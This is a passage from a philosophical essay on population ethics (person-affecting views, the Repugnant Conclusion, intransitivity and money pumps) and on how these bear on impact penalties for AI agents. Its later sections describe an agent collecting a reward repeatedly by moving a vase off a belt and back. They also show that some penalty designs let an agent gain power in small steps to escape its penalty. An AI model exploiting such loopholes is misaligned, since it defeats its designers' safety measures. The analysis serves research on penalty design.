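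Thornley argues against narrow views by adding a third option, which is to create both people with a welfare of 10. A defender of narrow views must then say which of the three options are permissible.

- If creating Amy alone is still permissible, we may give her a life barely worth living when we could have made her better off and created another person with a good life.
- If creating both is permissible, we may reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 in order to create someone with a mediocre life. Even the total view forbids this, because 20 is less than 100.
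- If only creating Bobby is permissible, adding an option that we may not choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

Thornley compares the last result to an anecdote about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry, learned there was also cherry, and switched to blueberry. This step rules out a menu-dependent ordering. A defender of menu dependence may well accept the result, and the harm formula produces it if Amy and Bobby each count as the same person across the options. Creating Amy alone leaves her 9 short of her peak, creating both leaves Bobby 90 short of his, and creating Bobby alone does no harm.

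But Thornley also asks for whose sake we must now create Bobby instead of Amy. It can't be for Amy's sake, since the switch replaces her good life with no life at all. If it were for Bobby's, we would presumably have had to create him in the original choice as well. Person-affecting views are supposed to explain obligations in terms of the people they protect, but this obligation seems to protect nobody.

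The same way of counting harm has an odd implication for twins. Suppose a couple can have no children, have Amy at welfare level 99 and Bobby at 100, or have Amy at 100 and Bobby at 99. However they divide their attention, at least one twin will be worse off than he or she could have been, and if they divide it equally, both will be. If such shortfalls count against having a child and a good life doesn't count in favor, the couple should have no children. Treating Amy in one outcome as the counterpart of Bobby in the other avoids this result, but it means no longer comparing each child only with himself or herself.

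Thornley argues against wide views with a case involving two levers. Pulling the left lever creates Amy at welfare level 1, and pulling the right lever prevents Bobby from existing at welfare level 100. If the levers are tied together, we can only pull both or neither, so we are choosing between Amy and Bobby, and a wide view forbids pulling both. If the levers are separate and we face them one at a time, each choice determines only whether one happy person exists, and neutrality seems to permit either option each time.

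If the rope makes no moral difference, pulling both levers is wrong even when they are separate, so anyone who has pulled the left lever must not pull the right one. If past choices also make no moral difference, nobody may pull the right lever, whatever they did before, so we are required to create Bobby. Person-affecting views deny this, so a wide view has to hold that either the rope or past choices make a moral difference.

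This proof does not use transitivity. It assumes instead that whether pulling the levers was permissible depends only on which people end up existing and how well they live. That is close to assuming that only outcomes matter, and a defender could reject it, since we do think that past promises affect what people may do now. Thornley allows that past choices may matter in some other cases, but argues that here Bobby's life can be the same whatever we did about Amy, and Amy's fate is already settled. A view on which permissibility depends on past choices could also imply that it is wrong for a couple to have a very happy child because they once declined to have an even happier one.

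Some views may narrow the problem. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer keeps the procreation asymmetry but holds that we can be required to create people whose lives contain less suffering instead of different people whose lives contain more, even when all the lives would be worth living. This explains some of the cases that trouble narrow views. But someone who used a separate lever to decide whether to create each of two such people would still need to know whether the first choice affected the second.

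### What a single ranking costs

A ranking of all populations has to include comparisons that its supporters would rather avoid. The total view ranks populations by their summed welfare, so 101 people with a welfare of 1 each rank above 10 people with a welfare of 10 each. More generally, for any population whose members all have excellent lives, a large enough population whose members all have lives barely worth living is better. Derek Parfit made this result famous as the Repugnant Conclusion, and he described such barely worthwhile lives as having little in them except muzak and potatoes.

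Giving up the total view is not enough to escape. The two-step argument that Coons resists, known as the mere addition argument, reaches the same conclusion, and Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, sets out a version in which nobody objects to the first step on behalf of existing people, because they gain from it. With 1,000 people in the original population, it might begin like this:

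| Population | Original 1,000 | Added 1,000 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | do not exist | 100,000 |
| A+ | 101 | 95 | 196,000 |
| B | 99 | 99 | 198,000 |

A+ is better than A by a principle Arrhenius calls Dominance Addition, under which a population improves if everyone in it becomes better off and more people with good lives join them. B is better than A+ because its total welfare is higher and equally distributed. This second step needs only the fairly weak principle that, if there are enough badly off people, raising them to the level of everyone else can compensate for a loss to the best off. Someone could accept this principle and still think that a hundred people must rise from 0 to 10 to make up for one person's fall from 20 to 10.

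Repeating the two steps, with suitable numbers each time, gives ever larger populations with lower welfare, until everyone's life is barely worth living. Each population is better than the one before, so by transitivity the last is better than the first. Coons and Temkin would stop the argument here, by counting the long transition from A to the last population or by denying that the comparisons form a chain.

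The first step of Francis's argument is also a case of Dominance Addition, since the hundred people go from 40 to 41 and ten billion people with good lives join them. Francis's argument uses this principle against neutrality, but the principle also helps to establish the Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who wants to use Francis's argument without accepting the Repugnant Conclusion has to reject the equalising step or rank C above A for some other reason. A critical-level view with α = 50 provides another reason. It ranks B below A because lives at 41 count against a population, but it ranks C above A because ten billion lives at 100 are well above the critical level.

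Other axiologies avoid the Repugnant Conclusion but imply that adding a miserable person can be better than adding people with decent lives, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose ten people have a welfare of 10 each, and we must add either one miserable person at −10 or ten people with decent lives at 2 each. Adding the miserable person lowers average welfare to about 8.2, while adding the ten lowers it to 6, so adding the miserable person is better on a view that ranks populations by average welfare. The ranking is the same on the critical-level view with α = 5, because adding the miserable person lowers the total value by 15, while adding the ten lowers it by 3 each, or 30 in all.

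People do sometimes reason this way. In the experiments in *Population ethical intuitions*, participants even judged it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average welfare. They gave more weight to total welfare when the researchers prompted them to reflect. Participants also judged that creating happy people was good, not neutral. This counts against the claim that neutrality is common sense, but their willingness to add suffering people makes their judgments an uncertain guide to any of these questions.

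Critical-level views also need a value for α, the critical level. On any such view, a large enough population with lives just above α is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Setting α high makes this easier to accept, since everyone in the larger population then has a fairly good life. But it also means that adding a person with a good life counts as making the world worse in more cases, which strengthens the Sadistic Conclusion.

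Variable value views try to combine the total and the average. They multiply average welfare by a number that grows with the size of the population but never passes a fixed ceiling, which limits the value of a population of barely happy people, however large it is. They lead to the Sadistic Conclusion too. Theodore Sider devised a formula that avoids both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion by giving the best-off person full weight, the next a little less, and so on. If each person's weight is that of the person above divided by 1.01, then Jim at 100 and Bob at 20 are worth about 119.8, while both at 60.1 are worth about 119.6. The formula ranks the second outcome lower even though total welfare is higher and equally shared. Greaves notes that Sider offered it only to show that such a theory was possible.

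Arrhenius has proved that this pattern is no accident. His impossibility theorems each take a short list of conditions that nearly everyone wants an axiology to meet and show that no axiology can meet them all. Typical conditions are these:

- if two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better;
- a slight loss to one of the best-off people can be made up for by gains at least as large to enough of the worst off;
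- adding people with bad lives is not better than adding people with good ones;
- the Repugnant Conclusion, or something close to it, is false.

According to Greaves, every impossibility theorem in population ethics so far includes some condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion, and the total view meets all the other conditions. Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion therefore gets around all of these theorems, and some philosophers do accept it, arguing that our revulsion comes from biases such as a poor grasp of very large numbers. Giving up on axiology or transitivity doesn't help much, because there are parallel theorems about which option one ought to choose, and Arrhenius has results that don't assume transitivity.

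Parfit hoped to keep a baseline-free ranking by making it less exact. We can reasonably say that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius without meaning that they were precisely equal. Parfit thought that populations could be "imprecisely equally good" in the same way when one has more welfare and the other has more of the best things in life. This relation is not transitive, so if B is only imprecisely as good as A+, the chain of comparisons no longer leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

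Arrhenius replies that the conflict of values need not arise. The lives at the bottom of the chain could contain all the best things in life for sixty years, followed by enough suffering to make them barely worth living. Parfit saw this possibility and set it aside. But if a vast population with such lives is better than A, then a population of the same size with duller but slightly better lives is better still, and the argument again favors a vast population with lives of muzak and potatoes.

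### The chemical plant

A practical argument for ranking the outcomes of AI systems directly is that an impact penalty applies to changes of all kinds, so it discourages good ones along with bad ones. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The system is rewarded for the amount it produces and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, relative to a baseline in which the plant is idle.

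Suppose the plant can use one of two reactions, each of which makes 10 units of product. Reaction X releases 2 kg of toxic waste, and reaction Y releases 5 kg of oxygen. The system scores 10 − 2λ for X and 10 − 5λ for Y, where λ is the weight of the penalty. It picks the toxic reaction at every λ between 0 and 5 and shuts the plant down above 5, so no setting makes it choose the harmless reaction. A penalty on all changes would also discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a way to do so at no cost.

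Lindner and colleagues trace the problem to the way a designer's wishes divide into two parts:

$$R(s) = R_{\text{task}}(s) + R_{\text{env}}(s)$$

The task part covers production, which the designer has thought about. The environment part is much easier to get wrong, because it has to cover how the system should treat everything that might happen outside the task, whatever the task is. They connect this with the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI of specifying everything an action should leave unchanged. An impact penalty is a rough stand-in for the environment part.

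If the designer could write that part properly, the baseline would be unnecessary. Suppose toxic waste has a value of −3 per kg and oxygen has a value of 0. Reaction X then scores 10 − 6 = 4 and reaction Y scores 10, whether the plant was idle or busy before. Subtracting the value of the idle plant from both scores would not change their order. The choice of baseline also doesn't change the order under the value-difference measures that Lindner and colleagues discuss, which add up differences in value between the baseline and the actual state, as long as gains and losses count equally.

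This approach requires a designer to supply the values. If the designer lists the toxic products but forgets one, that product gets a value of 0, and the system will treat it like oxygen. Lindner and colleagues consider how to specify such values an open problem, and point out that every attempt brings back the risk of error that the penalty was meant to reduce.

### Learning values from an arranged world

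An AI system might infer people's values instead of having them written down for it. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) that does this from the state of the world when the system arrives. The method assumes that people have been acting on their preferences for some time, and it looks for preferences that would make that state a likely result.

A vase in a busy room shows how the inference works. Suppose people would have knocked it over by now with 95% probability if they didn't care about it, and with 5% probability if they did. The vase is then 19 times as likely to be intact if they care. A system that started with even odds and sees the vase intact should now be 95% confident that people want it intact, even though nobody has told the system so.

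This inference produces a reward for states, which the system can use to rank outcomes without measuring impact. But Krakovna and colleagues say that the method brings back a starting state baseline, because the system infers people's preferences from the state in which it starts. If a cat had broken the vase an hour earlier, the system would have found shards and had much less reason to think that anyone valued vases. It would then have ranked outcomes differently, even though the family's wishes were the same. The state of the world is also a poor guide to what people want but have never been able to bring about. For example, a disease that nobody can cure leaves the same traces whether people hate it or don't mind it.

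The method of Shah and colleagues treats the starting state as evidence of what people want, and other evidence can outweigh it. For example, the family could tell the system that they had liked the vase. An impact penalty instead treats the starting state as the standard, so a system that departs from it loses reward even if everyone is pleased.

### A penalty for designers who don't know enough

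Designers of impact penalties can accept most of this criticism, because they don't offer the baseline as an account of what is good. In a passage Lindner and colleagues quote, Turner and colleagues suggest reading the penalty weight as the designer's belief about how badly the stated reward might be wrong. A designer who was certain that the reward covered everything that mattered would set the weight to zero. On this reading, the chemical plant example shows what happens when a designer knows that some waste is toxic and some is not, but leaves that distinction out of the measure.

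Uncertainty can justify a crude penalty even for someone who believes in a single ranking of outcomes. Suppose the plant might release an untested substance that has a 10% chance of being toxic and doing 100 points of damage per kg, and a 90% chance of doing none. The expected damage is 10 points per kg, so it makes sense to penalize the system for releasing the substance, although it is probably harmless. If most of a plant's possible by-products are like this, a penalty on all untested waste may be the best rule available. When tests show that a substance is safe, the penalty on it should be removed.

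This defence gives the baseline a more modest role than it had in the theories of harm and population. Alice's parents know how well off she would be in each world, yet according to the intuition of neutrality, they should still judge by where they start. A penalty designer with the same knowledge would not need a penalty. The defence also works only if the designer can build enough information into the measure to make it useful without specifying all the values it was supposed to replace, and the plant example shows that mass alone is not enough.

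Lindner and colleagues suggest that, while the designer is still learning, a high penalty could prompt the system to ask for feedback rather than avoid every large departure from the baseline. For example, the plant's controller would ask an engineer whether an untested substance was toxic before releasing it, and the answer would become part of the environment reward.

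## Does a moving baseline make choices intransitive?

Choices stay transitive when the baseline is fixed. Let $c(x \to y)$ be the value of moving from x to y when x is the baseline. Someone whose baseline stays at state *b* gives every option y the score $c(b \to y)$, and ranking options by a numerical score cannot produce a cycle. Two people with different baselines may rank the same options differently, but neither ranking contains a cycle.

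Choices can become intransitive when the baseline moves with the agent, so that after moving from x to y, the agent judges the next offer from y. The stepwise inaction baseline works this way, as does the intuition of neutrality when Alice's parents apply it one change at a time. The agent then uses a different ranking after each move, and these rankings may be inconsistent with one another.

### Adding up a round trip

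Suppose the agent judges each trade alone, without foreseeing later offers, and a unit of money is worth a unit of value to it. It accepts a move from x to y at any price below $c(x \to y)$, where a negative price means that the dealer pays the agent. If the dealer leads the agent through several states and back to the first, the most the dealer can hope to collect is just under

$$c(x_1 \to x_2) + c(x_2 \to x_3) + \dots + c(x_n \to x_1)$$

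For example, three moves worth 8, −1 and −1 add up to 6. The dealer can charge 7 for the first, pay the agent 1.50 for each of the others, and keep 4. If the sum is zero or less, the prices add up to less than zero, because each price is below the value of its move, and the dealer loses money. So a dealer can pump this agent exactly when *c* adds up to more than zero around some loop.

If an outcome ordering gives each state a score *v*, then $c(x \to y) = v(y) - v(x)$. Around any loop, each score is added once and subtracted once, so the total is zero. The stamp collector fails this test because each of her three swaps is worth at least 10 cents to her, which makes her total at least 30 cents.

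The same condition also tells us what an agent must be like if nobody can pump it. Suppose there are finitely many states and no loop has a positive sum. Pick any state as a start, and let *v(y)* be the largest total of *c* along any route from there to y. A largest total exists because going round a loop never adds anything. The best route to y is worth at least as much as the best route to x followed by the move from x to y, so

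$$c(x \to y) \le v(y) - v(x)$$

An agent that no dealer can money-pump therefore behaves as if it had an ordering of outcomes and subtracted a penalty, possibly zero, for each move. For example, if the tenant's near flat and far flat each score 2 and the small, distant flat scores 0, she values each move at the change in score, minus a penalty of 2 unless she is leaving the small, distant flat.

### An impact penalty as a toll

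In a static world, where nothing changes unless the agent acts, doing nothing leaves the agent in its present state. The stepwise inaction baseline is then simply wherever the agent is. If *u(x)* is the task value of state x and the agent earns reward for increasing it, the penalty formula of Krakovna and colleagues gives

$$c(x \to y) = u(y) - u(x) - \beta\, d(y; x)$$

Around a loop of choices, the task values cancel, leaving −β times the sum of the deviations. Deviations are never negative, so this total is never positive, and nobody can money-pump the agent, whatever β is.

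The agent may still refuse to move at all. Suppose two states have task values of 0 and 3, and βd is 5 in either direction. Moving to the better state is worth 3 − 5 = −2, and moving back is worth −3 − 5 = −8, so the agent stays where it starts. If it starts in the worse state, it would need more than 2 points of extra reward to accept the improvement. It loses no money to a dealer, but it forgoes 3 points of task value. A designer might accept that loss if they distrust *u*, but should lower β if they trust it.

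Under relative reachability, a round trip can carry no penalty. If outcomes are certain and γ_r is 1, an agent that can travel around a loop can reach the same states from every point on it, because it can always get from one point to any other. The deviation is therefore zero at each step. Only moves that cut off a way back, or some other option, carry a penalty. At γ_r = 0.99, reversible moves can carry small penalties too.

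### Ninety-eight cents for nothing

The plain person-affecting intuition has a positive loop, since the trip round Alice's three worlds adds up to 8. Rohin Shah has turned this into three trades:

- receive 1 cent to move from world 1 to world 2, since adding a happy person is neutral;
- pay $1 to move from world 2 to world 3, since it makes Alice much happier;
- receive 1 cent to move from world 3 to world 1, since dropping a happy person from the plan is neutral.

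Alice's parents end up in the world they started from, but 98 cents poorer. The cents they received matter only because someone who is exactly neutral needs a small reason to move. They could pay much more than a dollar, up to whatever the increase in Alice's welfare is worth to them.

The compromise that gives possible people some weight reduces the loss without removing it. Let *w* be the weight on the welfare of someone whose existence is not yet settled, and let *a* and *b* be Alice's welfare in worlds 2 and 3. The three moves are worth *wa*, *b* − *a* and −*wb*, which add up to

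$$(1 - w)(b - a)$$

With Alice's welfare levels, this gives 7.2 at *w* = 0.1, as before, and 4 at *w* = 0.5. The result reaches zero only at *w* = 1, when the parents give Alice's welfare full weight before she exists, as they would under the total view.

The discounted version also shows why the sizes of gains and losses matter. Bossert (2008) discusses a condition for rankings without numbers, which he names after Suzumura. It rules out cycles in which every option is at least as good as the next and one is strictly better. The condition is weaker than transitivity, and Bossert describes it as exactly what is needed to avoid a money pump. At a weight of a tenth, the three worlds contain no such cycle, because going back from world 3 to world 1 is a loss of 1. Yet the dealer can pay slightly more than 1 for that move and still profit from the others. The forbidden cycle appears once each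 option pairs a world with a sum of money, and for such pairs Bossert's condition is the same as the loop condition.

The four families of person-affecting views avoid Shah's trades. Before Alice is conceived, presentists take the first cent but won't pay a dollar to make her happier, because they don't yet count her. Necessitarians refuse to pay while world 1 is still available. Harm minimisers turn down the first trade if they know that world 3 is an option, since world 2 would leave Alice 8 below her best. Actualists may refuse the third trade, because if they stay in world 3, Alice is actual and has the best life open to her. So the argument is strong against the intuition as most people first state it, but someone attracted to that intuition can adopt one of these views instead, with the drawbacks already described.

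### Small steps and large ones

Being safe from a dealer does not guarantee transitive choices. We call y *worth moving to* from x when $c(x \to y)$ is above zero. Choices are transitive if, whenever y is worth moving to from x and z is worth moving to from y, z is also worth moving to from x.

It is if the deviation measure satisfies the triangle inequality, which says that a direct move never counts as a larger deviation than the same journey made in two steps:

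$$d(z; x) \le d(y; x) + d(z; y)$$

In a static world, this makes $c(x \to z)$ at least as large as $c(x \to y) + c(y \to z)$, so if both steps are worth taking, the direct move is too.

Relative reachability satisfies the inequality. If access to a state *s* falls from x to z, the fall is the change from x to y plus the change from y to z. The measure counts a gain in either step as zero, which can only make the total larger. This holds for every *s*, so it holds for the average. In the storeroom, pushing the box from the doorway to the aisle has a deviation of 1/4 and pushing it from the aisle to the corner has 2/4, which add up to the 3/4 for pushing it straight from the doorway to the corner. Attainable utility also satisfies the inequality when it averages the absolute changes, for a similar reason.

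With a moving baseline, a squared penalty can make "worth moving to" intransitive. Suppose three states lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, task value rises by 1.5 per unit, and the penalty is the squared distance moved, with β = 1. The agent moves from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, because each step is worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, but it refuses to move directly from 0 to 2, because that is worth 3 − 4 = −1. Even so, no dealer can profit by leading the agent in a circle, because the penalties make every round trip worth less than zero.

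The fault here is practical. If the agent can take steps of 0.01, it covers the same distance in 200 steps with a penalty of 0.0001 each, or 0.02 in total, compared with a penalty of 4 for a single leap. A designer might well choose squaring to punish large changes more than proportionally, but when the baseline moves at every step, squaring lets the agent make a large change with almost no penalty, provided it goes slowly.

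A milder form of this problem affects the scaling that Turner and colleagues use, which divides the change in attainable utility by the amount attainable after doing nothing. Suppose there is one other goal, and the agent could score 1 on it from state x, 4 from y and 9 from z. The penalty is 3/1 = 3 for moving from x to y and 5/4 = 1.25 for moving from y to z, for a total of 4.25. Moving directly from x to z has a penalty of 8/1 = 8. If the task values are 0, 3.5 and 5 and the penalty weight is 1, the two steps have net values of 0.5 and 0.25, and the direct move has a net value of −3. The divisor grows as the agent becomes more capable, so each further gain in capability is penalized less. An agent can therefore reduce its total penalty by gaining power in steps. Dividing by the same number at every step would restore the triangle inequality, though that number would soon be out of date.

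### Rewards for the journey

Positive loops can also arise from the task reward, with no baseline at all. In Krakovna's first version of that environment, an agent can collect the reward repeatedly by taking the vase off the belt and putting it back. If the reward is 50 points and the deviation is 1 each way, a round trip under the stepwise baseline is worth 50 − 2β, so the impact penalty makes the loop unprofitable once β reaches 25.

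A positive loop like this is a defect only if the agent cares about the states alone and the world would have stayed the same without the trades. A skier who buys a lift ticket, rides up the hill and skis down ends where she began with less money, but she hasn't been cheated, because she paid for the run. Someone who pays to have the lawn mown every week also keeps returning to the same short grass with less money, but without the payments the grass would be long.

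I doubt that Coons, who ranks transitions rather than states, can defend the person-affecting intuition in Shah's trades as the skier would defend her ticket. The trades change only which future the parents are heading for. No child is ever born, so the dollar the parents paid to make the child happier benefits no one.

### Compensation that nobody pays

Economists encountered this problem long before anyone wrote an impact penalty. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for judging reforms that help some people and hurt others. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of England's Corn Laws, which helped people who bought bread and harmed landowners. The test approves a reform if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never actually pay them.

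As Feldman recounts in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test can approve a reform and then approve its repeal. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, give an example that originally comes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman:

| | Before the project | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Mr 1 | 2 units of wheat | 1 unit of wheat |
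| Ms 2 | 1 unit of cotton | 2 units of cotton |

Both people prefer one unit of each crop to two units of either. After the project, Ms 2 could give Mr 1 a unit of cotton. He would then have one of each, which he prefers to his original two units of wheat, and she would be no worse off than before the project, so the project passes. Cancelling the project also passes. Back in the original state, Mr 1 could give Ms 2 a unit of wheat. She would then have one of each, which she prefers to two units of cotton, and he would still have the one unit of wheat that the project leaves him.

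The test allows for possible redistribution in the proposed state but takes the present state as it stands. This favours the proposal, whereas an impact penalty favours staying put. A moving baseline can therefore bias choices in either direction, and that direction determines whether loops come out positive.

Robin Boadway's 1974 version, which Feldman also describes, has an explicit positive loop. Each person's gain is the most money they could give up after a change and still be as well off as before, and losses count as negative. Boadway found two efficient divisions of the same goods between two people for which the gains and losses add up to more than zero when moving from the first division to the second, and again when moving back. Later work showed that this is the usual result when relative prices differ between the two divisions and people respond to prices.

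Scitovsky proposed approving a reform only if it passes the test and repealing it would fail the test. This prevents the two-step reversal, but Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, proved that the repaired test is still not transitive. Paul Samuelson instead proposed calling y better than x only if, for every distribution people could reach from x, they could reach one from y that is better for everybody. This comparison doesn't depend on the present distribution, but it leaves a great many reforms unranked.

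Just and colleagues think reversals rarely matter in practice. If the winners actually compensate the losers, nobody ends up worse off, and a series of such moves can never lead back to the start. Their example also assumes that an acre can grow either crop, so Mr 1 could have planted some cotton himself. If we count the improvements each state leaves open as part of that state, neither the project nor its repeal passes.

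They also argue that, unless production possibilities change, a reversal requires an inferior good, meaning one that people buy less of as they get richer. This seems too strong. Suppose each person's satisfaction is (wheat + 1) × (cotton + 1). A single unit of either crop gives 2, two units of one crop give 3, and one unit of each gives 4. Neither crop is inferior, yet Coleman's reversal still occurs. Their proof measures all compensation in one good, while in the example Ms 2 gives cotton as compensation and Mr 1 gives wheat.

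### Is "better than" transitive at all?

Larry Temkin thinks that betterness itself can be intransitive. If so, a cycle might sometimes be the right answer, rather than a sign that something is wrong with the agent, as we have assumed so far.

His main evidence, which he shares with the philosopher Stuart Rachels, comes from what Bosco calls spectrum arguments. One starts with a year of terrible torture. Two years of very slightly milder pain seem worse, and four years of slightly milder pain than that seem worse still. After 99 such doublings, the pain has faded to a barely noticeable discomfort that lasts 2⁹⁹ years. Each step seemed to make things worse, so by transitivity the mild discomfort is worse than the year of torture, but most people think the torture is worse.

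Bosco collects several replies. Alex Voorhoeve suggests that people attend most to whichever feature changes most. Duration doubles in each neighbouring comparison, so they give it great weight, but they focus on intensity when they compare the two ends. Broome doubts that anyone has reliable intuitions about such lengths of time. Others compare the sequence to the puzzle about removing grains from a heap, where a series of harmless-looking steps also leads to an absurd conclusion, yet few people conclude that logic is at fault.

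The philosopher Michael Huemer defends transitivity more directly. He thinks "x is better than y" just means that x has a higher degree of goodness, and that a thing's goodness does not depend on what we compare it with. Transitivity follows from these two premises. Temkin denies the second, so the argument will mainly convince people who already agree with Huemer. It also has little bearing on artificial agents, because a squared penalty produces an intransitive "worth moving to" relation without contradiction, whatever "better" means.

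Another of Huemer's arguments does not depend on definitions. Suppose four pains form a cycle, so that each is worse than the one before and the first is worse than the fourth. Someone has to suffer either pains 1 and 3 or pains 2 and 4. Pain 2 is worse than pain 1, and pain 4 is worse than pain 3, so the second pair seems worse. But pain 3 is worse than pain 2, and pain 1 is worse than pain 4, so the first pair also seems worse, and the pairs cannot each be worse than the other.

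This relies on the principle that making every part of a package worse makes the package worse. One of Temkin's own examples casts doubt on that principle. In it, someone must choose between giving one of 1,010 people 1,000 days of pain and giving each of them a single day. Spreading the pain seems better, although it adds ten days in total. But suppose the choice is repeated 1,000 times, with a different person facing the 1,000 days each time. Always spreading the pain would give all 1,010 people 1,000 days each, while always concentrating it would give 1,000 days each to only 1,000 people. Spreading the pain is therefore worse overall, even though it seemed better in each choice.

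The principle survives if spreading the pain was slightly worse each time because it involved more days of pain. But that is hard to believe of a single choice, since a day of pain barely disrupts a life, whereas nearly three years of it might ruin one. The trouble arises because an agent with a stepwise baseline treats the days already inflicted as settled and considers only what the next day adds. Someone who looked at the whole series would concentrate the pain, and could do so without giving up transitivity.

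Huemer also offers an explanation of why so many people accept the cycles. We often judge how bad something is by how strongly we recoil from it, and our feelings don't grow in proportion to large quantities. A billion years of mild pain does not feel a thousand times worse than a million years of it. If that is why the mild end of the spectrum seems tolerable, the intuition is weak evidence against transitivity. I find this more convincing for the spectrum of pains than for Alice, since her case involves one person and small numbers.

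### The population paradoxes without transitivity

One attraction of giving up transitivity is that the mere addition argument seems to lose its force. If A+ is better than A and B is better than A+, one could accept both claims and still deny that B is better than A. Arrhenius, in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (2022), argues that this does not get rid of the problem. The numbers here are illustrative:

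| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 |
| A+ | the same 1,000 at 101, and a million others at 1 |
| B | all 1,001,000 people at 2 |
| C | all 1,001,000 people at 3 |

Setting C aside for now, the two steps of the mere addition argument imply that A+ is better than A and B is better than A+. Most people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion would add that A is better than B. These three judgments are consistent if we give up transitivity. But each population is then worse than one of the others, so whichever we choose, we could have chosen a better one. If an act is right only when no alternative has a better outcome, every available act is wrong.

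Some people accept this and call the situation a moral dilemma. Arrhenius finds that implausible, because it should at least be possible to avoid doing wrong. The alternative view, that no option is wrong when none is right, also has a problem. Suppose we add an option that is worse than A, A+ and B, in which everyone has a terrible life. Choosing it would clearly be wrong, yet on this view it would have the same status as the others.

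He therefore replaces transitivity with a much weaker requirement, that every set of populations must contain at least one that is not worse than any other in the set. The three comparisons above violate this requirement too, so the paradox remains. The proof works even if the ranking of two populations depends on which others are in the set, as long as the three principles behind the comparisons hold in every set.

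An agent with no positive loops always meets this requirement in its own choices. Its valuations come from scores and tolls, so no move is worth making from the state with the highest score. Even the agent with the squared penalty therefore has a state where it can stop. In this respect, intransitivity is fairly harmless unless the best options form a cycle.

Other philosophers hope to avoid the paradox by discussing only which choices are permissible, not which outcomes are better. Whether a choice is permissible can depend on what other options are available. For example, harm minimisers let Alice's parents choose world 2 only if world 3 is unavailable. So permissibility seems to have no property like transitivity on which the paradox could rest.

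Arrhenius gets round this by stating each principle as a link between options on the same menu. Let all four populations be available:

1. Everyone in C is better off than everyone in B, and the two are the same size, so choosing B is wrong.
2. If choosing B is wrong, so is choosing A+, which has the same number of people, less equality and a lower average.
3. If choosing A+ is wrong, so is choosing A, which is worse for the original thousand and lacks a million good lives.
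4. If choosing A, with its excellent lives, is wrong, so is choosing a population with barely worthwhile lives, such as C.

Every option is now wrong, and no step compared options across different menus.

If the same people exist wherever possible, Meacham's harm formula gives a harm of 1,000 in A, 2,000,000 in A+, 1,099,000 in B and 98,000 in C. A does the least harm, so the formula permits A and forbids A+, which breaks the chain at the third step. Arrhenius considers the principle behind this step the most doubtful, though he has other theorems that replace it with weaker ones. Anyone who uses the formula to break the chain therefore has to defend forbidding an option that is better for everyone in A, and denying transitivity does not help with that defence.

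## Does planning ahead remove the inconsistency?

Alice's parents lose 98 cents because they consider one offer at a time. *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped* (Shah, 2022) calls this a local decision rule and contrasts it with a global rule, which picks a whole plan at once. An agent can also choose one step at a time while taking into account the choices it predicts it will make later. We call this a predictive rule.

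A rule that judges each action without considering later ones is a poor model of how people choose. In the comments on Shah's post, Michael St Jules points out that buying food and eating it are separate actions, so someone who ignored later actions would have no reason to buy food. Shah replies that the series of trades only illustrates a fault in how the intuition evaluates outcomes. If so, better planning may protect the parents from this dealer without correcting the fault.

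### Choosing a whole plan

The dealer offers a cent to add Alice, asks a dollar to make her happier, then offers a cent to drop her again. Parents who see all this in advance have four plans:

| Plan | World they end in | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 1 | 0 |
| Add Alice, then stop | 2 | +1 cent |
| Add Alice and pay to make her happier | 3 | −99 cents |
| Accept everything | 1 | −98 cents |

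No sensible global rule picks the last plan, because refusing everything leads to the same world without the loss. The dealer's scheme therefore fails, but the intuition still ranks the other three plans in a circle, so whichever one the parents pick, they would prefer another. World 2 with an extra cent is better than world 1, since adding Alice is neutral. World 3 is better than world 2, since a dollar makes her much happier. World 1 is better than world 3, since leaving her out is neutral and saves 99 cents.

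They need another rule to break the circle. Necessitarians ignore Alice, so they take the cent and stop at world 2. Harm minimisers refuse everything, because the only shortfall is then the cent the parents don't get.

St Jules prefers an approach from Teruji Thomas, which applies a voting method to the pairwise comparisons. One such method, beatpath, in effect ignores the weakest comparison in a circle of three. If we count a dollar as one unit of welfare and measure strength by the size of the advantage, the weakest is the one-cent advantage of world 2 over world 1, so parents who follow beatpath refuse everything too. All these rules are menu-dependent, so the parents have to know what the dealer will offer later before they can judge the current offer.

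### Predicting later choices

Parents with a predictive rule reason backwards. They know that, once in world 3, they would accept a cent to drop Alice. Paying a dollar to make her happier would therefore lead them back to world 1, 99 cents poorer than if they had stayed in world 2. So they accept the cent to add her and refuse to pay the dollar. They end up a cent richer, but Alice is only slightly happy because her parents can't trust themselves not to drop her later.

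A cleverer dealer can still profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice notes that some money pumps work even on agents who correctly foresee every offer. One for Alice's parents, who are again heading for world 1, might go like this:

1. The dealer offers to guarantee world 1 for 50 cents.
2. If they refuse, the dealer offers them world 3 for 99 cents.
3. If they refuse again, the dealer offers them a cent to move to world 2. If they refuse that as well, they stay in world 1 and pay nothing.

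At the last offer, the parents would take the cent. Refusing world 3 would therefore lead to world 2, so they would pay for world 3, where Alice is much happier. This means that refusing the guarantee would lead to world 3 at a price of 99 cents. Since they are neutral about adding Alice, they pay 50 cents for the guarantee instead. They could have had world 1 for nothing by refusing all three offers.

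Parents who follow a local rule do better against this dealer. They see no point in paying 50 cents for a world they already expect, or 99 cents to add a happy person, so they refuse both offers and then accept the cent. Planning ahead therefore protects against one money pump but exposes parents to another, which supports Shah's view that the problem is in the comparisons themselves.

### An offer that comes after the birth

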